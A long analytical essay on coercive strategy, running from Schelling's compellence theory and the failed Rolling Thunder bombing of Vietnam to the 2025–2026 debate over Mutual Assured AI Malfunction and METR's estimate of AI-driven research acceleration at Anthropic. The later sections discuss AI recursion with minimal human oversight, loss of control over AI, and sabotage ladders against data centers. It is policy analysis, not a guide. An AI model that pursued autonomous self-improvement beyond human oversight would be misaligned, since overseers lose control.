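The United States used force as a form of bargaining in Vietnam, although it never fought the limited nuclear war that Kaufmann and Schelling had tried to plan. It bombed the North from 1965 to 1968, partly to make the government in Hanoi stop supporting the Viet Cong insurgency in the South. The campaign failed, and critics of the civilian strategists cite it more than anything else. They usually blame Schelling, who had named and analyzed this use of force.

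### Why gradual bombing looked sensible

In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling (1966) used the term "compellence" for using threats or limited force to make an opponent act or stop acting, whereas deterrence keeps an opponent from acting. Deterrence is like parking across a road and leaving the next driver to decide whether to crash, while compellence is like driving at a parked car to make it move, fast enough that only the other driver can prevent a collision.

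Schelling argues in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of the same book, that compellence therefore requires more than deterrence does. The opponent has to know what to do and by when, and has to believe that the pressure will stop once it complies.

Gradual bombing seemed to follow from this reasoning. Bombing gives a government a reason to yield only if yielding would prevent further damage, so an attacker should begin with minor targets and threaten to destroy the most valuable ones later. Going slowly also gave Washington a chance to stop if China or the Soviet Union seemed likely to enter the war.

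The same chapter gives good reasons to doubt coercive bombing. Bombing would make any concession by Hanoi look like surrender, which made conceding harder. Schelling suspected that Washington did not know how much control Hanoi had over the Viet Cong, or which kinds of help mattered most. He also warned against mismatched timetables, such as bombing for six weeks and promising to stop once the Viet Cong had been quiet for six months.

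### The evidence for Schelling's influence

Schelling was connected to the bombing through John McNaughton, a Harvard law professor who became one of McNamara's closest advisers on Vietnam. Sent (2006) recounts in *Some Like it Cold* that Schelling and McNaughton became friends while working on the Marshall Plan in Paris. When Paul Nitze offered Schelling a Pentagon job in the winter of 1960–61, Schelling recommended McNaughton instead and promised to advise him.

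The documents show that McNaughton favored a policy much like the one Schelling described. In late 1964 he set out a choice between a "full/fast squeeze," which the Joint Chiefs preferred, and a "progressive squeeze-and-talk." The second option combined messages to Hanoi with "a crescendo of additional military moves," and the United States could speed up, slow down or stop at any point. This resemblance does not show that McNaughton took his ideas from Schelling.

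The claim that Schelling helped plan the campaign rests on later recollection. In *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), Fred Kaplan describes a conversation in which McNaughton asked Schelling what sort of bombing would send Hanoi the right message. Schelling thought the bombing should last no more than a few weeks but could not say what it should consist of, and Kaplan concluded that he "was stumped." In a 2005 article excerpted in History News Network's *Nobel laureate Thomas Schelling's little-known role in the Vietnam War*, Kaplan wrote that Schelling played a "crucial role" in formulating the strategy. That description fits Kaplan's own anecdote poorly, since Schelling has no plan to offer in it.

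Daniel Ellsberg had studied bargaining theory and joined McNaughton's staff in August 1964. In *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, a draft for a discussion group, Ellsberg (1970) considered it "highly unlikely" that officials had deliberately applied Schelling's theory. General Maxwell Taylor and Walt Rostow, an economic historian on the White House staff, had proposed coercing North Vietnam as early as 1961. Ellsberg thought Schelling had expressed in general terms what many people in and around the government already believed.

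Officials also had the recent example of the Cuban missile crisis. According to Robert Kennedy's memoir, McNamara had defended a blockade as limited pressure that the government could increase as needed. Ellsberg had doubted that Cuba influenced the Vietnam decisions until he reread this passage in the memoir, which closely matches the arguments of 1964.

Gavin takes the opposite view in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, writing that the Johnson administration applied Schelling's belief in graduated bombing through McNaughton's plans. Schelling probably did help McNaughton think about force as a way to send a message, but the evidence that Schelling designed the campaign is much weaker.

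But Schelling endorsed an early use of the method. In August 1964 President Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam after two reported attacks on American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. In a passage of *Arms and Influence* that Ellsberg quotes, Schelling praised the strikes' clarity as a reply, calling them "an expressive bit of repartee." Later research found that the second attack, which had prompted the strikes, almost certainly never happened, though Schelling could not have known that.

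### Operation Rolling Thunder

The main campaign, Operation Rolling Thunder, began in March 1965. Johnson and McNamara controlled it closely from Washington, adding targets in stages. It lasted more than three and a half years, until October 31, 1968, so if Schelling did advise stopping after a few weeks, the government did not follow his advice. Clodfelter (2015) puts the total for Rolling Thunder and the Linebacker campaigns of 1972 at a million tons of bombs on North Vietnam. Rolling Thunder accounted for most of that total. The United States lost more than 900 aircraft, and a commonly cited estimate of North Vietnamese civilian deaths is 52,000.

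Washington never settled on one purpose for the bombing. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Bombing as a Policy Tool in Vietnam* deals separately with cutting supply lines, punishing the North, breaking Hanoi's will, helping negotiations and boosting morale. A campaign that failed at one of these might still succeed at another, which made it easier to continue the bombing.

The bombing destroyed much of North Vietnam's small industrial base, but the country's allies replaced many of its losses. CIA analysts estimated that each dollar of damage cost the United States $6.60 in 1965 and $9.60 in 1966. North Vietnam sent about 35,000 soldiers south in 1965 and perhaps 90,000 in 1967. In the summer of 1966, a group of academic scientists studying the war for the Pentagon found that the bombing had "no measurable direct effect" on Hanoi's ability to support the fighting at its current level.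 Their report helped turn McNamara against further escalation, so outsiders helped end the policy as well as develop the thinking behind it.

### The messages Hanoi received

American officials assumed that Hanoi would understand the bombing as they meant it, but their messages were confused from the start. In February 1964 Johnson and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, publicly warned those directing and supplying the insurgents. Infiltration grew, and the United States did nothing about it. The strikes that August were a response to attacks on American ships. When the Viet Cong then attacked American aircraft at Bien Hoa and an officers' quarters in Saigon, Washington did not retaliate. Johnson also campaigned that year as the candidate who would keep Americans out of a larger war.

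The bombing pause of May 13 to 18, 1965, was no clearer. *When Narratives Clash* (Cooper, 2017) repeats a former Pentagon official's story that Rusk compared the pause to a telephone call that Hanoi had failed to answer. The official added that Rusk never explained why Washington had not let the phone ring longer.

Ellsberg thought that better knowledge of Schelling's work would not have solved the problem. Officials kept their demands vague because they disagreed about what to ask for and did not want to commit to terms they might have to abandon. Precise demands would also have started a public debate that Johnson wanted to avoid. Schelling had offered an excuse for vagueness by suggesting that Hanoi might find it less humiliating to meet a demand nobody had stated openly. That was possible, but leaving the demand unstated conflicted with his own requirement that the opponent know how to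 make the pain stop.

Hanoi's leaders probably understood the most important point about the Americans, which was that the public did not regard South Vietnam as vital. They had reason to expect that the Americans would eventually leave if North Vietnam held out and inflicted heavy losses.

### Stakes and threats

The other mistaken assumption was that bombing would hurt Hanoi more than giving up the war in the South. Ellsberg's concept of "critical risk" helps explain the error. Suppose a government would lose Y by yielding and T if the attacker carried out its threat. The government should yield only if it thinks the chance that the attacker will carry out the threat is greater than Y/T, which is the critical risk.

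Suppose, using invented numbers, that T is 100 in both Cuba and Vietnam. If Soviet leaders would lose 10 by removing the missiles from Cuba, they should yield once they believe the threat is more than 10% likely to be carried out. If Hanoi's leaders would lose 80 by abandoning the South, they should hold out unless they believe that likelihood is above 80%. The same threat could therefore work in Cuba and fail in Vietnam.

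The American threat was also less believable in Vietnam than it had been in the Cuban missile crisis. In 1962 the United States could have destroyed the missiles in Cuba by force, and the public strongly supported Kennedy. In Vietnam, bombing Hanoi could not remove the insurgency from the South, and destroying the North's cities would have risked war with China and caused revulsion at home. *Coercion Theory* (2020) concludes that North Vietnam eventually coerced the United States, by making victory require more sacrifice than Americans would accept.

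In April 1967, a reviewer of *Arms and Influence* in The New York Review of Books raised a different objection, asking why Hanoi's giving in would end what was largely a civil war in the South. Schelling had acknowledged that Hanoi's control there was uncertain, but that uncertainty was a reason not to begin a campaign meant to save South Vietnam.

### The SIGMA war games

Officials could see these problems at the time. Between 1962 and 1967 the Joint Chiefs' staff ran the SIGMA games, in which senior officials and officers played the governments involved in the war. The *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* describes three teams of about fifteen players each.

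In one of the 1964 games, General Earle Wheeler, who chaired the Joint Chiefs throughout Rolling Thunder, led the team playing North Vietnam. Kempster's *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (1985) reports that Wheeler's team responded to the bombing by sending more troops south. When the game ended, the Americans were still bombing and South Vietnam was in worse shape than ever. The Hoover Institution credits the games with predicting even the dates when the bombing would begin and the Marines would land at Da Nang.

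*The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) points out that the games produced much the same result even when the players, rules or scenario changed. After the first game, in 1962, the communist team said it had been trying to win, even if that took years, while the American team seemed to be trying not to lose. Under Secretary of State George Ball later asked Rusk why the government was considering air attacks that a recent game had shown to be ineffective.

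Other players dismissed the results. LeMay thought the games gave too little weight to air power, and McNamara complained that they put human emotions ahead of rational calculations of damage. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the findings reached President Johnson, but Robert Johnson, a State Department official who ran a related study, believed the president had probably read about them.

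The war games made someone argue Hanoi's side and respond to each American move, which plans for sending signals tended to leave out. They could not prove how Hanoi would behave, and the American generals were only guessing at what it would do. The games also complicate the case against the civilian strategists, who had helped develop a method that exposed the weakness of coercive bombing, even though a general used it better than the secretary of defense did. Sent notes that Schelling had run similar exercises for the Joint Chiefs' war-games agency in 1961, with McNaughton and Bundy among the players.

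The professional intelligence analysts were skeptical too. According to The New York Times, the government began bombing despite their judgment that it would not make Hanoi end its support for the Viet Cong, though most agencies thought Hanoi might reduce that support for a while to gain a respite. Robert Johnson's study group could not suggest another strategy that would prevent a communist victory. The lack of an alternative helps explain why officials went ahead, but it is a poor argument for a policy they had good reason to expect to fail.

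### RAND's interviews with prisoners

In 1964 RAND began interviewing Viet Cong prisoners and defectors in South Vietnam. The first team, led by the political scientists Joseph Zasloff and John Donnell, found that the Viet Cong were disciplined and believed in their cause. According to a later account, McNaughton said after their briefing that if they were right, the United States was on the side that was going to lose.

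Leon Gouré, a RAND specialist on the Soviet Union, then took over the project. In 1965 and 1966 he reported that air and artillery attacks were wearing down Viet Cong morale, and that villagers often blamed the guerrillas for drawing fire. Officials welcomed his reports, and Gouré briefed McNamara and other leaders.

Several RAND colleagues thought he was choosing the evidence that supported air power. Prisoners may say what their captors want to hear, and defectors are a poor sample of those who keep fighting. If one fighter in ten is demoralized, and demoralized fighters are five times as likely as others to be interviewed, they will make up about 36% of interviewees. Most interviewees had experienced attacks in the South, so they could reveal little about whether bombing the North would change Hanoi's policy.

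Konrad Kellen, another RAND analyst, reread the interviews and concluded that the enemy was very unlikely to break under any pressure the United States would apply. RAND replaced Gouré in 1967. Its staff had found and corrected a serious error, but the first team had been closer to the truth, and the correction came after the war had expanded.

The political scientist Chalmers Johnson, a former RAND consultant, complains in ZNetwork that RAND seldom based its work on concrete research into real societies. The interviews are an important exception, but for two years a client eager for good news received the findings it preferred from them.

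In October 1969 six RAND analysts wrote to *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* calling on the United States to withdraw all its forces from Vietnam within a year, whatever Hanoi or Saigon did. They were Ellsberg, Kellen, Melvin Gurtov, Oleg Hoeffding, Paul Langer and Arnold Horelick, whose analysis of the Cuban missile crisis Schelling had praised as one of the best available. The six wrote as individuals, but some colleagues were furious, fearing that RAND would lose its government contracts.

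### Brodie's charge against the economists

In 1971, after leaving RAND for the University of California, Los Angeles, Brodie published "Why Were We So (Strategically) Wrong?" in *Foreign Policy*. He argued that economists had been very good at comparing weapons but usually knew little about diplomatic history or politics, and often did not realize how much this mattered. Their methods could help a government choose the cheapest way to achieve a goal, but were much less help in judging whether the goal was worth a war or how a revolutionary movement would respond to bombing. Brodie had once recommended economics as the model for a science of strategy, so he was criticizing an approach he had helped promote.

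Ellsberg, himself an economist, had reached a similar conclusion the year before. He wrote that strategic theorists nearly always presented a crisis as a duel between the president and one enemy leader, leaving out divisions within each government and society. The criticism was a little unfair to Schelling, who had warned that coercing a government is different from coercing a person, and that some governments may have to fall before their countries can comply. But Schelling did not work out what the warning meant for Hanoi, or for an American president who needed public support.

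Brodie's charge explains the weakness of the theory better than it explains the decision to bomb. McNaughton was a lawyer, Taylor was a general, and Rostow had made his name as a historian. Brodie's own training in politics and history did not keep him from a worse idea than anything in McNaughton's plan. In a footnote to his 1966 book on escalation, quoted in the New York Review of Books article, he suggested that "imaginative use of special types of nuclear weapons" might have gone far toward defeating the Viet Cong.

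### Schelling's responsibility

Some officers blamed the civilians for the way the United States fought. An Army officer writing in The Wilson Quarterly accused Schelling and the political scientist Robert Osgood of falsely assuming that nuclear weapons had entirely changed warfare, though he placed more blame on Johnson's failure to mobilize the public. The Joint Chiefs had wanted to begin the bombing with a sudden, heavy attack on targets that included the port of Haiphong and an airfield near Hanoi.

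The faster, heavier bombing that the Chiefs preferred probably would not have worked better. North Vietnam had few industrial targets, and the insurgents in the South needed relatively few supplies from outside. Supporters of heavier bombing cite the intense air campaign of December 1972, which came just before a peace agreement, but by then Washington was asking for much less. The agreement let North Vietnamese troops stay in the South, and Saigon fell in 1975. The Chiefs' preference does show that officers shared the civilians' belief that bombing could coerce Hanoi. The two groups disagreed mainly about how fast to escalate.

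Officials also had their own reasons to bomb North Vietnam and could have done so without Schelling's work. In a February 1965 memo recommending sustained reprisals, McGeorge Bundy put the odds of success "somewhere between 25% and 75%" and argued that the policy would be worthwhile "even if it fails," because the United States would be seen to have tried. In a memo that March, McNaughton assigned 70% of the weight among American aims to avoiding a humiliating defeat. Gelb and Betts concluded in *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979), based on the government's records, that its leaders generally knew the costs and poor prospects and chose middle courses anyway.

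This is a good defense against the charge that Schelling caused the war, but he still bears some responsibility for the ideas. He gave officials a sophisticated account of bombing as communication and praised its first use. *Arms and Influence* discussed how a similar campaign might work against China, where, Schelling wrote, nuclear weapons "are sure to be considered." Lawyers, Guns & Money (2005) accused one critic, Todd Gitlin, of exaggerating Schelling's contribution to the war, and the same complaint applies to Kaplan. But Ellsberg was right that the strategic theorists were far too confident about sending clear signals.

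Accounts of Schelling's later feelings conflict. Sent writes that he never apologized for his role or reflected on it. Denis Healey, a former British defense secretary quoted in Powerbase's *Thomas Schelling*, remembered him expressing guilt in "a moving address" to a strategic studies conference after visiting Vietnam. Healey may have meant the Institute for Strategic Studies' *Tenth Annual Conference* (1968), where Schelling gave a paper on the uses of force in the nuclear age. In 1970 Schelling and other Harvard faculty resigned as government consultants to protest the invasion of Cambodia, and he lost his access to classified information.

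## The Superintelligence Strategy proposal and its critics, 2025–2026

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper about AI that would greatly outperform people at nearly every kind of thinking. It argues that states should deter one another from racing to build such a system by threatening to sabotage the attempt. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction." It proposes that states apply the coercion gradually, an approach that had failed in Vietnam.

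### The authors and their appeal to Kahn

None of the three authors had a military career, but their distance from government varies. Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, and is the only one who clearly belongs to the AI-risk community. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board and a national commission on AI and security that Congress created. Like Charles Hitch, he is an outsider only in a loose sense. Wang founded Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI companies and has worked for the Defense Department.

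The paper appeals to Kahn by name and uses the term "escalation ladder," which he made famous in a 1965 book describing 44 steps from a minor crisis to all-out nuclear war.

This vocabulary helped the proposal get a hearing. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI-risk community, had written that governments should be willing to bomb rogue data centers. A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post about MAIM on the forum LessWrong, thought MAIM was not very different from Yudkowsky's proposal. But Yudkowsky had not mentioned concepts such as escalation ladders, which the commenter thought would show neutral readers that a writer understood how hard the task was. The same vocabulary can also make a new proposal sound better tested than it is.

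### How MAIM is supposed to work

The argument begins with an "intelligence recursion." *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defines this as fully autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems design their successors with very little human oversight. People currently use AI to help with this research, but progress might become much faster if AI did all of it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has talked about doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or even a month.

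A country that started a recursion a few months before its rivals might therefore end up far ahead. It could then disable other countries' nuclear forces or develop weapons that nobody else could match. It might also lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone. Rivals would have reason to fear the project whether it succeeded or failed, and a promise to use the AI peacefully would not reassure them.

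They could also do something about it. The most advanced AI systems need billions of dollars' worth of computer chips, in data centers so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most AI companies have poor security and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

A state might begin by secretly sabotaging a training run, the long computation that produces a new model, and then attack the data centers if the project continued. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney extends the list to assassinating researchers, firing conventional missiles and setting off nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before.

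The last part of the plan is meant to keep this threat from causing a war. Governments would discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals panicked, and eventually let others check where their chips were and inspect their data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM would hold off a dangerous race for some years, until states could agree on something more stable.

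Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival's project before it is finished rather than retaliate afterward. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program. The proposal is both a prediction that states will behave this way and a recommendation that they should organize their relations around it, and someone could accept the prediction but still think the recommendation dangerous.

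### RAND's critique

RAND responded on March 13, 2025, with *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr had both taught at American military colleges. They are the closest equivalent in this debate to the professionals of the 1950s, although civilians such as Brodie helped create their profession.

Mazarr later summarized their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argued that the threat lacked credibility because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there was no obvious point at which to attack. A country might also think it could finish its AI project before anyone stopped it. The three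 critics feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror," with each side watching the other so closely that misunderstandings became likely.

The objection about targets is stronger against missile strikes than against cyberattacks. Destroying the whole American AI industry would take an enormous campaign, but an attacker might delay one project by corrupting its software or cutting its power. The objection about intelligence applies to both, since a saboteur also has to know which project is dangerous and when it becomes so.

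Mazarr also argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of nuclear deterrence by making a first strike the normal way to enforce the rules. This is a good criticism, but the comparison is inexact because a data center is more like a weapons factory than a missile silo. A country that loses a data center can still retaliate, so sabotage would not create the pressure to fire early that worried Schelling.

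### When the threat would deter

The critics' best argument was that a country would gain little by giving in, because it would lose its program either way. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as writing that stopping would carry "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack."

A simple model shows why this is a problem. Suppose a country's AI program is worth L, so stopping costs it L. If the country races and succeeds, it gains V. The chance that a rival sabotages it first is p, and in that case it loses L plus some extra cost c, such as damage to its power grid. The expected value of racing is (1 − p)V − p(L + c), and the value of stopping is −L. Stopping is better only if:

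p × c > (1 − p) × (V + L)

If sabotage destroys the program and does no other harm, c is zero. The threat then fails unless sabotage is certain, because the country has nothing more to lose by trying. With V = 10, L = 2 and p = 0.8, c must exceed 3, so the extra harm must be more than one and a half times as bad as losing the program. If the chance of successful sabotage is only 50%, c must exceed 12, and a threat to do that much extra harm starts to look like a threat of war.

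The result depends heavily on assuming that stopping means losing the whole program. Hendrycks and Khoja mainly want to deter especially risky methods such as a recursion. If a country that avoids those methods can keep its ordinary AI program and loses nothing, c has to exceed only 0.5 with the same values for V, L and p. If p also rises to 90%, the threat works even when c is zero.

A country could also expect to lose much more than L by holding back if it thinks its rival will go ahead anyway and become dominant. If it puts that loss at 5, c has to exceed 6.75 when p is 80%. MAIM is therefore most likely to work when each side can see that the other is holding back, which makes the transparency measures essential to deterrence.

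In its simplest model of the race, RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the choice facing the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Their economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but the model predicts that they will sabotage each other. Hendrycks and his coauthors, by contrast, want to use the threat of sabotage as a way out of the dilemma. The RAND paper also considers repeated dealings between the two countries, in which sabotage today can affect cooperation later.

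### Can sabotage help when deterrence fails?

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, published a reply to the critics in September 2025, arguing that MAIM could be useful even against a government determined to build superintelligence at any cost. Small acts of sabotage would show that other countries were alarmed and willing to go further. Linking the threats to a recursion would make slower methods more attractive. The racing country would have to divert money from research to protection. If it protected its project and refused to negotiate, others would have clear evidence of its hostile intentions.

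The point about cost is persuasive, because delay can be valuable even if nobody changes their mind, and the deterrence model leaves out that value. But hardening a data center is much weaker evidence of hostility, because a frightened country would do the same to defend itself. If hardening were a sign of aggression, Wohlstetter's recommendations for protecting American bombers would have been one too.

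The reply also says that MAIM does not require a country to know who sabotaged it. That is true if the purpose is only to cause delay. But an escalation ladder is also supposed to send a warning, and a company that finds a ruined training run may blame a software bug or the wrong government. A state would therefore have to choose between hiding its role and making its warning clear. Mueller notes in a later essay that attacks small enough to conceal may also have limited effects.

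Other critics came from within the AI-risk community. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky helped found, tested the proposal against standard conditions for deterrence. One condition is a clearly communicated red line, a limit that triggers a response when crossed. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Abecassis argued that a recursion might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to react. They replied that most projections put the time at months or years, and that a transparency system could support earlier red lines if necessary.

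They also argued that an unclear red line can deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But this does not prove that the threat worked, because rivals may have had little reason to attack the grid. Delaney describes how a country could exploit unclear limits by adding computing power gradually, so that no single increase seemed worth a crisis.

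In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney questioned whether a leader could get so far ahead, since the finished model is a set of computer files that China could probably steal. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that a recursion might enlarge a small lead too quickly for past gaps to be a useful guide. Delaney later added that China might not catch up even with a stolen model, because it has fewer chips to run the model on.

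Hendrycks and Khoja's broadest reply was that their critics were blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. Governments might consider sabotage even if nobody had published a theory of it. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want international norms to become more accepting of attacks on dangerous AI projects. If norms changed in this way, a nervous government could more easily justify such an attack, even if its intelligence was wrong.

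Delaney estimated the chance that MAIM would happen, with China as the saboteur. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he thought there was a 60% chance that China would delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figures are personal judgments, open to the complaint Rapoport made in 1964 about estimates of nuclear war. But Delaney gives his arguments for each figure, so readers can substitute their own numbers.

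### Strategists and AI specialists in the same debate

By late 2025 the two communities were publishing together. In September, RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, released the volume *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Miles Brundage had worked on policy at OpenAI. Most of the other contributors were scholars of international relations, and one of the editors, Michael Horowitz, had recently served in the Pentagon.

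Brundage forecast that by 2027 AI would be able to do most economically valuable work on a computer, and warned that competition was already making companies careless about safety. But Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thought a long period of uncertainty about rivals' progress would be more dangerous than a fast and open race.

James Fearon, another political scientist, challenged MAIM's assumption that superintelligence could give one country control over its rivals. To defeat a nuclear-armed rival safely, a country would have to destroy nearly all of the rival's weapons at once or stop nearly all of them in flight. Its AI could not test either plan in realistic conditions, and the rival could respond with decoys, hidden weapons and more submarines. In a hypothetical first strike on 100 weapons, with an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, there would still be a 63% chance that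 at least one survived.

Fearon also pointed out that North Korea has a tiny economy but can deter an invasion by much richer countries. An AI-driven economic boom would therefore give the United States or China limited power over the other. His argument draws on the kind of knowledge that a machine-learning researcher might lack. A government could still overestimate AI, however, and Fearon accepted that even a modest improvement in first-strike ability could make a crisis more dangerous.

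Mueller addresses the problem of mistaken beliefs in his own essay. He suggests that governments could discourage attacks on AI projects by protecting them, threatening retaliation or offering reassurance, but these methods can conflict. Delaney lists remote sites for data centers among the policies that would suit supporters of MAIM, because a remote data center can be sabotaged with fewer deaths. But Mueller observes that putting a target near civilians can discourage an attack by giving the attacker more reason to fear escalation.

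Threatening to retaliate in kind may also fail, because a country losing the AI race might gladly accept damage to its own program in exchange for damage to the leader's. Mueller compared this to trading a rook for a queen. He also thought China might prefer to let American companies make the expensive discoveries and then copy them. Under that plan, China would have more reason to spy on those companies than to sabotage them.

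In the same volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe were also skeptical about conventional arms control. They argued that military and civilian AI look so similar that inspectors could not tell them apart without seeing valuable secrets. They proposed that leading countries and companies form a cartel to set standards that would keep military systems recognizable. If they are right about inspections, the transparency MAIM needs will be very hard to get.

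In April 2026 RAND published a more developed alternative, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026). Frelinger and Mueller take the danger of an all-out race seriously and, like Hendrycks and his coauthors, draw on the Cold War. But they want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defenses against new AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster however the race goes, without trying to win or slow it.

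AGI Rideout has a clear precedent in Wohlstetter's work on bombers, since it would reduce what an enemy could gain by attacking first. Its weakness is the reverse of MAIM's, because protecting the AI industry makes it a less tempting target but also makes it harder for outsiders to stop a reckless project. If the main danger is losing control of the AI, protecting data centers from attack does not reduce it.

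Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium," would combine public promises not to attack AI projects with better intelligence, continued investment in AI and protection for society as a whole. It depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, as he expects, with no single moment at which a rival faces defeat. In another RAND publication, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) also try to turn these polarized arguments into practical strategies.

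The outsiders made a proposal specific enough for others to criticize, and the professionals improved the discussion of deterrence, nuclear forces and inspection. This is good evidence that AI-risk strategists should be heard, but poor evidence for adopting MAIM, because the people who knew most about deterrence were among its strongest critics.

### Who pays for the work

The outsiders and the professionals have a funder in common. RAND pays for its work on the geopolitics of AGI, including the 2025 volume, with its own income and gifts from donors. These donors include Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, the investor Jaan Tallinn and Longview, all prominent supporters of work on catastrophic AI risk. Open Philanthropy has also been a major funder of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings.

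Donors who cared about AI risk therefore supported people on both sides of the MAIM dispute, which makes it hard to argue that they simply paid for the conclusion they wanted. They may still have influenced which questions received attention, since a strategist funded to study superintelligence is less likely to work on something else.

Many of the people involved also have ties to AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Good Ventures, took part. Hendrycks has advised Elon Musk's xAI and Wang's Scale AI, each for a symbolic salary of one dollar. Wang joined Meta in June 2025 to lead its effort to build superintelligence, three months after proposing a way to restrain the race to build it. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply appeared in *AI Frontiers*, which Hendrycks edits and his center funds.

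These ties are a reason to check the argument's more dramatic claims, though they do not make it wrong, and they also give the authors knowledge of the industry. Mueller warned in his essay that companies and individuals have strong incentives to exaggerate what AGI could do because it attracts investment. The early RAND strategists had a comparable problem because their client, the Air Force, wanted bombers and missiles, but it did not own shares in the companies that made them.

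### Evidence from inside Anthropic

MAIM is much more urgent if AI is already speeding up AI research. The best evidence so far comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked for eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

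METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast on the main index as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

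This strongly supports the first part of the outsiders' premise. AI is helping a leading company build better AI, and by METR's central estimate the effect is large. Hendrycks and his coauthors look better on this point than the missile-gap forecasters did, because outside investigators examined internal data and found a change in the predicted direction.

The second part of the premise is that a recursion would make a small lead decisive. Suppose one country is six months ahead at the old rate of progress. If it moves twice as fast for a year while its rival continues at the old rate, the lead grows to 18 months' worth of progress. At ten times the old rate, the lead would grow to nine and a half years. METR's finding is much closer to the first case, and the rival might also speed up, copy the leader or steal its models. People still take part in Anthropic's research, so that research is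 not yet a recursion as Hendrycks and Khoja define it.

It is unclear how long that will remain true. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That projection extends a short and uncertain trend, mostly measured on tasks with clear answers. But the evidence makes it risky to plan around Mueller's 2025 expectation that AGI would not appear before the 2030s. Mazarr may still be right that progress will be uneven, but it could also be very fast.

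METR's experience is less encouraging for the rest of MAIM. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. A company that withholds such information from its competitors is unlikely to share it with a foreign government, which supports Vaynman and Volpe's worry about inspections.

The assessment also shows how hard it would be to tell when a red line has been crossed. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that accelerates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. METR could not be sure even with extensive private data and the company's cooperation, both of which an intelligence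 agency deciding whether to sabotage a data center would usually lack.

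## What the cases share and whether they carry over to AI

Like METR at Anthropic, the nuclear strategists had to answer some questions without decisive evidence, but on others they had very good data.

| Case | Question | Evidence available | Who could check the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franck's group, 1945 | How long would the American lead in atomic bombs last? | Direct knowledge of the physics | Other physicists | About right |
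| Brodie, 1946 | Could the threat of retaliation prevent atomic war? | Public and wartime records | Any reader, for the logic | Right about deterrence, wrong about the bombs |
| Paxson, 1950 | Which bomber should the Air Force buy? | Cost and performance estimates | Air Force officers | Rejected, with good reason |
| Wohlstetter's team, 1951–54 | Where should the Air Force base its bombers? | Air Force plans and data | Officers and other RAND analysts | Largely sound, partly adopted |
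| Missile-gap forecasters, 1957–61 | How many missiles would the Soviet Union build? | Good on tests, poor on deployment | Intelligence agencies, but only later | Far too high |
| Geneva experts, 1958 | How small a nuclear test could instruments detect? | One underground explosion | Scientists, after more tests | Too optimistic |
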